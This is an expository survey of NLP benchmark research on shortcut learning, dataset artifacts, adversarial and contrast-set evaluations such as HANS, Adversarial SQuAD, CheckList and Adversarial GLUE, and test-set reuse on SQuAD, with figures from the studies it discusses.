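The lexical overlap rule assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in it, including hypotheses that are unbroken strings or complete clauses from the premise. In MNLI's training data, the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The 261 exceptions may not teach a model to drop it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not (for example, "I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can handle these by learning another shortcut, based on negation.

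An ordinary test set would miss the problem because the exceptions are so rare. They make up 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training items, or less than 0.07%. If the test set has a similar mix, a model that gets every exception wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

HANS has 10,000 items for each rule. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates per rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, and filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd. Every verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in the grammatical patterns the templates need. The possible answers are implied and not implied, so chance accuracy is 50%.

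"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) trained four models on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether a premise implies a hypothesis. It then tested them on HANS, which includes examples where a simple rule gives the wrong answer. The rule is to answer yes whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise. All four models were almost always right when the rule gave the correct answer, but when it failed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, did better than the others on some sentence types. It got 39% right when the premise was a sentence like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis was "The actor saw the doctor". But it got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

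HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers got 76% of a HANS sample right, compared with 92% on MNLI in Nangia and Bowman's study. Three linguists got 97% on HANS. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether the hypothesis was implied (75%) or not (77%), so they were not following the rules that the models seemed to follow.

### Were the data or the models to blame?

A model's behaviour depends on its training data and its architecture, or how it processes input. One of the four models in the HANS experiment, SPINN, receives each sentence with a diagram of its grammatical structure. It did better than two simpler models on the subsequence and constituent items, although all three were trained on MNLI. So MNLI contains some evidence against the rules, and architecture affects whether a model picks it up.

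Earlier research had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a sentence's subject from its object. So BERT probably had the information it needed for the swapped sentences, and McCoy and colleagues argue that training on MNLI did too little to make it use that information when judging what follows from a sentence.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested this by adding 30,000 HANS-like items to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%. None of the new items appeared in HANS, but they came from the same 30 templates. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except that the model that ignores word order still failed where word order matters. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but the model that ignores word order dropped from 72.4% to 66.0%, and SPINN from 67.0% to 63.9%.

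The models might have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also left some templates out of the training data and tested the models on those. BERT handled new sentences that begin with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably". But when the only passive sentences in the training data were ones that did not imply the hypothesis, BERT got 0% on passives that did, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut about passives. On a separate set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the extra training helped a lot with short sentences and a little with long ones. Adding counterexamples therefore fixes failures that someone has already identified and helps somewhat with others.

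A more recent experiment, on fact-checking, is even stronger evidence that the data is at fault. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained models to decide whether a text supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't provide enough information. Dataset makers have to construct the items for the third category, and an easy way is to use a standard placeholder that means "no evidence" as the text. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, from the model family that first passed the human score on SuperGLUE, on items made this way. It correctly identified all the new placeholder items, but none of the 54 human-checked items where the text was related to the claim but did not settle it.

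They then repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions and can attempt the task without further training. It handled the difficult items well at first. After fine-tuning on placeholder items, it failed in the same way as DeBERTa in each of the five runs, while fine-tuning on a mixture of item types prevented most of the loss. The architecture was the same throughout, so the training data must have caused the failure. The model lost a skill it already had because a simpler strategy was enough for the items it was trained on.

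### Datasets written by language models

Researchers now often use language models to write test and training items because models are cheaper and faster than crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions, had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, and trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. BERT's accuracy was 96% on GPT-4's items, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

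The models repeated themselves far more than people did. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Some of the words that predict the label, such as "There" and "couch", came from the example in the instructions. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's items but only 72% on new human-written ones, so GPT-4 seems to have adopted the workers' patterns and used them more consistently.

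Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 items per dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. A dataset maker who checked only the labels would have judged GPT-4's items to be better than SNLI's. The study used 2023 models with one fixed prompt and no filtering, so newer models with more varied prompts may do better.

### Attempts to remove artifacts

Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that it is hard to fix a test by deleting the items that contain telltale cues. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a cue for the other two classes, where it still occurs. Models can also learn something useful from easy items, such as that a dog is an animal.

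Liu and colleagues removed about a third of SNLI's training items, those with the strongest patterns, and retrained a model called ESIM. Its accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9% on hard items but fell from 97.6% to 92.1% on easy ones, and its overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The gap between easy and hard items narrowed, but about two thirds of that change came from lower accuracy on easy items. When trained on only the 4% of items with the fewest patterns, ESIM scored 62.5% on easy items and 53.8% on hard ones, compared with 48.9% on hard items after training on a random sample of the same size.

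Another approach keeps all the items but gives less weight in training to those that a hypothesis-only classifier answers confidently. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) reports that this reduced a small model's agreement with the hypothesis-only classifier from 49.85% to 45.00%, while its accuracy on SNLI barely changed (89.30% to 89.10%). It is hard to say whether this is an improvement, because a perfect model would agree with the classifier exactly as often as the classifier is right, and the paper gives that rate as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The chart of how the method's strength affects the results also uses simulated data, so the paper is weak evidence that the method works.

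A model can also sometimes pick the right option on a multiple-choice test without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't always a shortcut. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling, which is close to answering the real question. The paper's tool asks three models to answer from the options alone and to guess the question, and it flags the item only if the answer is right and the guess is wrong. Its judgments matched human ones 82% of the time.

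Balepur and colleagues also found that earlier fixes had created new flaws. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, added options that a language model had written and that were meant to be wrong. Scores fell, as intended, but some of the new options were implausible and others were correct.

It is also possible to write new items without the known cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had two language models write NLI items about recent Wikipedia text, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions that ruled out well-known cues such as negation in contradictions. Human volunteers checked the labels. Eight other language models then answered the items, both in full and with all the nouns deleted. To compare the models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated how much of its performance above chance each one kept,

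R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (score on the full item − chance).

With nouns deleted, every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57%). When everything except nouns and verbs was deleted, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items (62 to 74%) than on the MNLI-style ones (42 to 59%). So current models still use the old cues when they are available, even on items they can't have seen in training.

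The same models scored between 93 and 98% on the complete cue-free items, so they can also make the inference without a known cue. The set has only 148 cue-free items, and in most cases only one volunteer, not a native English speaker, checked the label. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which could account for some of the difference between the two styles. A model can score well on MNLI itself either by following the cues or by understanding the sentences, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that a high score there neither confirms nor refutes understanding.

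## What happened when the test questions were rewritten?

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a question's meaning or on a shortcut by rewriting the question and checking whether the answer changes when it should. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups did this with SQuAD, GLUE and other static benchmarks. Models that had scored near or above human level on the original questions did much worse on the rewritten ones. In the studies that also tested people, human scores usually stayed almost as high as before.

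### Two opposite mistakes

A model can get a rewritten item wrong by being oversensitive, which means changing its answer when the meaning is the same (for example, because of a typo), or by being overstable, which means keeping its answer when the meaning has changed. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) illustrates overstability with the sentences "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". A model that treats them as equivalent has missed that they are about different people and years.

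Oversensitivity was familiar from image recognition, where researchers could make a program mislabel a photo by adding noise too faint for a person to see. Text has no equivalent, because changing a single word can change the meaning of a paragraph, and programs in 2017 could not paraphrase reliably enough to provide a substitute. Jia and Liang therefore tested for overstability, which would result from word-matching shortcuts like those that models later used on HANS. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) describes a related problem, in which question-answering systems rely on a few words of the question even when the other words should matter.

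### A distracting sentence in SQuAD

According to one SQuAD passage, Peyton Manning, at 39, is the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl, and the previous record holder, John Elway, won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and BiDAF Ensemble, one of the better models of the time, correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", even though the new sentence gives a jersey number instead of an age, and both the number and the game differ from those in the question.

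They produced such sentences in four steps, which they explain with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question so that its answer can no longer be the original one. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. The question becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
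2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list covering 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park". For a person's name the list has "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

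Each question can have up to five approved sentences. In the main version of the test, Jia and Liang tried each one on a model and kept the one that led to the worst answer. In a milder version, they added one approved sentence at random. The table shows F1 scores on 1,000 SQuAD questions. The human score comes from a majority vote of three crowdworkers, and the models' average for the random sentence is calculated from the sixteen individual scores in the paper.

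| | Original passage | One sentence at random | Worst of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The worst-case version is unfair to people because a different group of three answers the question for each added sentence, and one careless group out of five is enough to make the answer count as wrong. The random version is the better comparison, and there people's scores fell 3.4 points while the models' fell almost 29. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they took the new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so only 27.3% of the time, so most of their errors were ordinary slips.

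Jia and Liang checked 100 failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could pass as a real answer to the question. Seven others had small grammatical faults ("The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters"). Faulty added sentences therefore explain very little of the drop in the models' scores. Jia and Liang developed the method on four of the sixteen models and tried it on the other twelve only afterwards, so it was not tuned to all of them.

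Of the questions that BiDAF Ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a string of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of the questions on which it failed. The model also did better on short questions. Changing one word in a short question can make the added sentence look irrelevant, whereas a long question has many other words that still match it. One would expect both patterns from a model that looks for the part of the passage with the most words in common with the question.

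In a harsher attack, a program searched for ten words, in any order, that would make a particular model answer wrongly. The resulting gibberish, full of words from the question, cut the average score of the four main models from 75.7 to 6.7. This attack requires thousands of queries per question and access to the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. It also transfers poorly to other models. BiDAF Ensemble scored 2.7 on gibberish tuned to it, but between 46.4 and 60.9 on gibberish tuned to the other three. The attack with grammatical sentences better indicates how a model would handle ordinary text, and its random version needed no knowledge of the model.

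All sixteen models are older than BERT, and a later model might have learned to resist this attack without learning to read more carefully. Jia and Liang tested this by retraining BiDAF on questions with distracting sentences from the first three steps. Its score on the worst-case test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to its 75.1 on unaltered questions. They then put the distracting sentence at the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, and the original scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of the passage and a few specific names.

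### Small edits by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited the test items themselves, usually so that the correct answer changed, whereas adding distracting sentences leaves the question and its answer unchanged. In one dataset, the model has to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs. One true sentence says that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face. The researchers changed "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three" or "similarly" to "differently", and each change made the sentence false. A contrast set is the small group of edited items made from one original.

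The edits change an item's answer but keep most of its wording, so any telltale words are still there. Collecting more items in the old way would not have this effect, because the new items would have the same patterns. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who made a dataset write the edits, because they know best which skill they meant to test. They also recommend writing them without looking at a model's answers, so that the edits don't drift towards one model's quirks. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items.

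They edited ten datasets and tested a model at or near the best published score on each.

| Dataset | Skill | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | checking a sentence against two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | judging film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | putting events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | attaching phrases in a sentence | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
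| PERSPECTRUM | telling whether an argument is for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | counting and arithmetic about a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | working out whom a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | applying a text to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | answering yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

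The drops range from 4.6 to 25.7 points. RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, lost 15 points on BoolQ, which is also part of SuperGLUE. Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing the drops across datasets, which differ in size, metric and style of editing.

The last column gives their stricter measure. A model is consistent on a set only if it is right on every item in it, including the original:

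ŷ(x′) = y′ for every item x′ in the set,

where ŷ(x′) is the model's answer and y′ the correct one. Consistency is the percentage of sets that pass. It falls as sets get larger, even for a model that makes unrelated mistakes. For example, a model that is right on 80% of items would get all three items in a set right only about 51% of the time. Consistency should therefore not be read as accuracy, and on BoolQ, where there are only 70 sets, it has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

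Each IMDb set pairs one original review with one edited review that has the opposite verdict. BERT misjudged 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews, and it got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, nearly the same as the share of failed pairs, so BERT almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. In nearly all of the failed pairs, it must therefore have given both reviews the same verdict. A model with 93.8% accuracy on the original test showed overstability in more than one pair in five.

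The grammar results are worse. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program that Gardner and colleagues tested attached both phrases correctly in only 17.3% of such pairs, which suggests that it mostly relied on the words before the phrase. The same type of program scores 95.7% on a standard collection of parsed sentences, which contains too few sentences like these for the score to reveal the problem.

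To check whether the edited items were harder, members of the research team answered at least 100 originals and one edited version of each, on four datasets. None of them answered items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref, while the models' scores fell by 9.6, 4.6, 15.2 and 15.1. Harder items could therefore explain nearly half of the models' drop on Quoref but hardly any of it on IMDb. The researchers did not run this check on DROP, MC-TACO or BoolQ, so the two largest drops in the table have no human comparison.

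Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A model that fails on them lacks the skill in at least those cases, but a model that passes may still fail on other edits, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits to any item. The researchers add that ordinary test sets have the same limit, which is easy to forget when scores are high. Doing well on a published contrast set therefore does not show that a model understands the task.

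### Testing one ability at a time

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that starts from a list of abilities, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events, rather than from a dataset's own items as contrast sets do. It borrows from software testing, where engineers check a program's behaviour without looking at its code. A tester writes up to three types of test for each ability. The table gives one example of each type, with the failure rates of Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative.

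| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | Google's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | writes simple items with a known answer | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | makes a change that should not affect the answer | replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction | adding "You are lame." to the tweet must not make its rating more positive | 34.6% |

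Invariance tests look for oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer when it shouldn't, and directional tests can reveal overstability, where it keeps its answer when it should change. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues took pairs of Quora questions that asked the same thing and changed a name in one of them, so that "What does India think of Donald Trump?" was paired with a question about John Green. BERT still treated 35.1% of these pairs as the same question, and RoBERTa 30.1%. Both models had scored above humans on GLUE's Quora dataset.

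BERT's larger version had an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, also above the human score, but it failed on very short passages. It got every item wrong on a test that asked, for example, who is not an actor if Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor. When the passage had the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is", it named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it named the woman as the doctor only 3.2% of the time.

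These failure rates show which abilities are missing, but not how often a customer would run into the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the tests in their tables partly because the failure rates were high. Most tests come from templates that a tester fills with different words, so a single weakness can produce hundreds of failures. For example, BERT failed all the items that contrast life before and after becoming an agent (or some other profession), while RoBERTa failed none, although the two models did about equally well on the Quora dataset. Both models were also at a disadvantage on sentiment tests where the correct answer was "neutral", because they had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative". Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral when the model gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds.

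Users of the method found faults that they cared about. The Microsoft team behind a similar sentiment service already had its own tests for negation, but in about five hours with CheckList it found many bugs it had not known of. In a separate experiment, eighteen people with experience in language technology had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. Those without CheckList found an average of 2.2 problems that they considered worth investigating. Those who had only the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the list.

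### Attacks on GLUE

Testers using CheckList choose by hand what to check, whereas Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE* mainly with programs that search for changes that fool a model. They applied 14 attack methods to five of GLUE's nine datasets. Some methods swap words for near-synonyms or insert typos, such as "hu ge" for "huge". Others rearrange sentences or append irrelevant text such as a web address. In one case, changing "bubble" to "bybble" turned a model's verdict on a film from positive to negative. The benchmark also includes items from CheckList and from Jia and Liang's test, and others that people wrote while trying to fool a live model.

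The programs generated attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models. Wang, Xu and colleagues kept an attack only if it also fooled the other two models, and they dropped word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining item, which stayed in if at least four of them chose the original label.

Models did far worse on the 4,978 items of the finished test than on GLUE. The averages below cover only the five datasets.

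| Model | GLUE | Adversarial GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

The automatic attacks in the test include only items that had already fooled BERT and RoBERTa models, so the low scores for those two are partly a result of the selection. They do not mean that a typo makes BERT wrong two times out of three. BERT did worse than random guessing on every task, which would be strange on an ordinary test but not on one made of items it was likely to get wrong. ELECTRA was not used to select the items and still scored lower than RoBERTa, so the models do share many of these weaknesses.

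In the paper, the average attack method turned between 2% and 7% of the items that a model had originally answered correctly, depending on the dataset, into altered items that fooled the model and passed every filter. These figures understate the weakness of any single model, since an attack had to fool all three models to count, but they are far below the 42% to 71% that the same attacks appeared to achieve before filtering.

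More than half of the machine-generated word-level attacks that passed the automatic filters were bad test items, since crowdworkers rejected 53% to 71% of the ones they saw. According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of machine-generated attacks were invalid, meaning that they changed the meaning of the text or misled the human annotators as well. The detailed figures for the word-level attacks don't support that. About 90% to 95% of them were discarded, but filters removed most of these automatically because they failed to fool the other models or changed too many words. People rejected only 10% to 14% of all the attacks. A reported drop in performance on automatic attacks is probably overstated if no one has checked the attacks by hand.

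Wang, Xu and colleagues also report that people were right on 85% to 92% of the items that passed, but this is weak evidence that the items are clear. The researchers compared one randomly chosen worker's label with the majority label. Since they kept an item only if four out of five workers agreed, a score of around 80% or more was guaranteed.

### Was it the model or its training data?

Even a well-made item can be unfair to a model if the training data contain nothing like it. The model may fail for that reason alone, and a few examples might be enough to fix the problem. To check for this, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took a model that had done badly on a challenge set, trained it further on a small number of items from that set, and then tested it again on both the challenge set and the original benchmark.

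Liu, Schwartz and Smith distinguish three outcomes. If the model now does well on both tests, the original training data were too narrow. If neither score changes, the weakness lies in the model. If the score on the original benchmark falls, that suggests the two datasets reward conflicting patterns. They applied the method to Jia and Liang's SQuAD test and to five sets of altered MNLI items, using two pre-BERT models for each task.

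| Challenge set | What is different | Gap after a little training | Score on the original benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | almost gone | unchanged |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | almost gone | unchanged |
| Spelling errors | a misspelled word | about the same | unchanged |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | about the same | unchanged |
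| Numerical reasoning | pairs of sentences about quantities | gone | much lower |
| Adversarial SQuAD | a distracting sentence | about 60% closed | lower |

The NLI model ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data, to close more than 90% of the gap on the word overlap and negation sets. So the objection is largely right for these two sets, and the failures are weak evidence of what such a model could learn. But the original score was still misleading, because a developer who looked only at it would not have known that the model needed the extra 100 examples.

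The models did not improve on spelling errors, even when Liu, Schwartz and Smith gave one of them a way to read words letter by letter. They call this kind of result a fundamental weakness of the model. That may be too strong, since a model that learns nothing from a small sample could still learn from a large one, or from a different kind of pretraining. The length mismatch result is even weaker evidence of such a weakness, because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on that set.

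Models can also close the gap by replacing one shortcut with another, as they did on the numerical reasoning set. It is implausible that they learned arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules were enough to get more than 80% of the set right. For instance, about a third of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those have the label "neutral". The researchers suspect that models also learned a shortcut on the SQuAD test, where the distracting sentence always comes last. This fits Jia and Liang's finding that training BiDAF on such examples didn't help once the sentence moved to the beginning.

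The two successful cases are open to the same doubt, because a model could do well on them by learning to ignore one fixed phrase. Ruling that out requires testing the retrained model on a different kind of distraction, as Jia and Liang did. *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples* (2019) reports an extreme case in which models trained on altered questions reached close to 98% on new questions altered in the same way, but did little better than guessing on the original test, RACE, a collection of reading questions from examinations. Any claim that extra training has made a model more robust therefore needs to include scores on the original benchmark. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes that most later research on inoculation had dealt with NLI rather than question answering, leaving the drop on the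 original SQuAD questions largely unexplored five years later.

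## Did researchers overfit the test sets by reusing them?

Developers competed on SQuAD's leaderboard for years, and Stanford scored every submission on the same hidden questions. Many people suspected that the competition had inflated the scores, because developers who kept only the changes that raised their score could end up with models that suited those particular questions and not others like them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists this among critics' complaints about benchmarks. In 2020 researchers checked SQuAD for this problem by writing new tests. They found almost no inflation from reuse, but the models did much worse on some kinds of text from outside Wikipedia.

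### How reuse can inflate a score

A held-out test measures a model fairly as long as its developer chose the model without any information from the test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows how easily this condition fails. A developer tests a model, sees the score, has a better idea and builds a second model. The second model depends partly on the first one's test score, so the test is no longer independent of it. Adaptive overfitting is the score inflation that builds up when developers do this many times. It can happen even if nobody sees a test question, because developers can learn something about the questions from the scores alone.

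Picking the best of many models by itself inflates the top score a little. Suppose 100 developers each submit a model with a true accuracy of 82.3%, the official human exact-match score on SQuAD. On the 9,533 test questions, each model's score would typically differ from 82.3 by about 0.4 points by chance. If the models made unrelated errors, the best of the 100 would score about one point too high. The first system to beat the human score beat it by a third of a point.

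A deliberate attack can inflate scores far more. Someone could submit random answers to a yes/no test many times, keep the submissions that happened to score above 50%, and let them vote on each question. The vote would score well above 50% on this test but about 50% on any other. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019), the worst-case inflation on a yes/no test with n items grows in proportion to √(k/n) after k submissions, so four times as many submissions double it. This result describes the worst case and doesn't measure how much ordinary developers inflate scores.

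### Three reasons for a lower score on a new test

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, set out to measure it on SQuAD 1.1 by rerunning old models on new questions. A model could do worse on the new questions for several reasons, so they split the difference into parts. Let S be the old test set and D the source it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its source. L is the model's loss, which falls as the model improves. (For SQuAD, think of the F1 points that the model misses.) L_S is the loss on the old test, and L_D is the average loss over all the items that D could supply. Then

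L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

- The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, is the effect of adaptive overfitting. It is negative if the old test makes the model look better than it is.
- The distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, is the effect of moving to a different source.
- The sampling gap, L_D′ − L_S′, is the luck of the draw in the new test. (Miller and colleagues call it the generalization gap.) Nobody had tuned a model to the new items, so ordinary statistics apply, and on the new Wikipedia test the margin of error averaged 0.6 F1 either way.

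The equation is true by definition, because L_D and L_D′ cancel. It is useful when researchers can hold one of its parts fixed. If the new test comes from the same source as the old one, the distribution gap disappears, and any drop larger than the sampling gap is adaptive overfitting.

### Rebuilding SQuAD

Miller and colleagues therefore copied SQuAD's original procedure as closely as they could, using the original code where they had it. They took 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using versions from around June 2016. Crowdworkers wrote and answered the questions with the same instructions and interface as in 2016, for the same pay adjusted for inflation. The two differences were that the researchers used another crowdsourcing platform because the original had closed, and that each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

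Miller and colleagues then repeated the process with New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched passage lengths to SQuAD's, so the source of the text was almost the only thing that changed. Developers had submitted whole programs to SQuAD, so the researchers could run more than 100 of them unchanged.

To compare the models with people, three of the researchers took the tests themselves. Each practised on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the reference answers, and then answered about 1,000 questions from every test set. They averaged 95.1 F1 on the original SQuAD questions, above the official human score of 91.2. XLNet, the best model in the study, also scored 95.1. BERT had beaten the official human score in 2018, but it scored below these readers, who had learned what SQuAD's reference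 answers look like.

The table shows how many F1 points models and people lost on each new test. The slope is the average number of points gained on the new test for each extra point on the original.

| New test set | Questions | Average loss, all models | Loss, BERT-Large | Loss, human readers | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
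| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

### Almost no inflation on Wikipedia

On a chart of new scores against old ones, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, and the order of the models hardly changed. XLNet came first on both tests, and BERT-Large went from eighth to ninth. If developers had overfitted the old test, the later models should have lost the most on the new one, because their developers had learned from more earlier results, and the points would have levelled off towards the top.

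The line's slope is below 1, which is slight evidence of overfitting. XLNet lost 2.7 points, while a version of BiDAF, an older model, lost 0.7. But the human readers, who had not been tuned to the old test, also lost 2.7 points. A likelier explanation is that the new set contains more faulty items, which lower scores most for readers who would otherwise have answered correctly. When Miller and colleagues removed malformed questions and answers by hand, the models' scores rose by 0.86 points on average. Still, each human score has a margin of error of more than a point either way, so the comparison could miss an inflation of about a point among the top models.

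SQuAD's development set provides more evidence. Developers had downloaded it with its answers and constantly used it to choose between models. Even so, scores on it closely matched scores on the hidden test, except for three models that had been trained on the development questions. Choosing models by their development scores therefore caused no visible overfitting.

### Rankings carried over, levels did not

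Moving from Wikipedia to Reddit or Amazon is a natural distribution shift, meaning a change of source that nobody designed to fool the model. Models' scores fell far more after this shift than they had on a new set of Wikipedia questions. Human readers' scores fell by about three points on Reddit and Amazon, barely more than on the new Wikipedia questions, so harder questions can't explain the models' losses.

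Scores on the original SQuAD still predicted scores on the new sources well. A straight-line fit accounted for 97% of the variation between models on the New York Times test and 89% on Amazon. Models near the top of the SQuAD leaderboard were therefore good choices for answering questions about product reviews, but their SQuAD scores greatly overstated how often they would be right. BERT-Large scored 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon, where people scored 92.1. There were exceptions to the ranking, such as XLNet, which fell from first place to 34th on the New York Times test, though a close variant of it stayed near the top.

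On Amazon, the better models lost fewer points, as the slope of 1.36 shows. The BiDAF version lost 21.0 points and the XLNet variant lost 9.2. Some of this comes from the scale, since a model that scores 95 has little room left and small differences near the top represent large differences in skill. After Miller and colleagues stretched the scale at both ends, the Amazon slope fell to 0.95.

The researchers could not find out what made the new passages hard for the models. Reddit questions have a somewhat different mix of answers (names, numbers, phrases), but that mix predicted a loss of only two or three points, compared with the actual loss of 14. Differences in sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and the kinds of reasoning involved predicted almost none. Extra training data helped Delphi, which was trained on SQuAD and five other datasets and scored 88.0 on Reddit, three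 points more than the XLNet variant. Many other models with extra data were no more robust than the rest.

Miller and colleagues also tested the models with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. Models that scored higher on SQuAD generally did better there too, but SQuAD scores predicted these results less well, accounting for 73% to 79% of the variation.

### From test reuse to a narrow source

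In terms of the equation, the adaptivity gap was close to zero and the distribution gap was large. The SQuAD score was a fair estimate of how often a model would correctly answer new questions that similar workers wrote about Wikipedia. It overstated progress when people treated it as a measure of reading in general. All of SQuAD's training and test passages came from Wikipedia, so the leaderboard gave developers no reason to build models that could read anything else.

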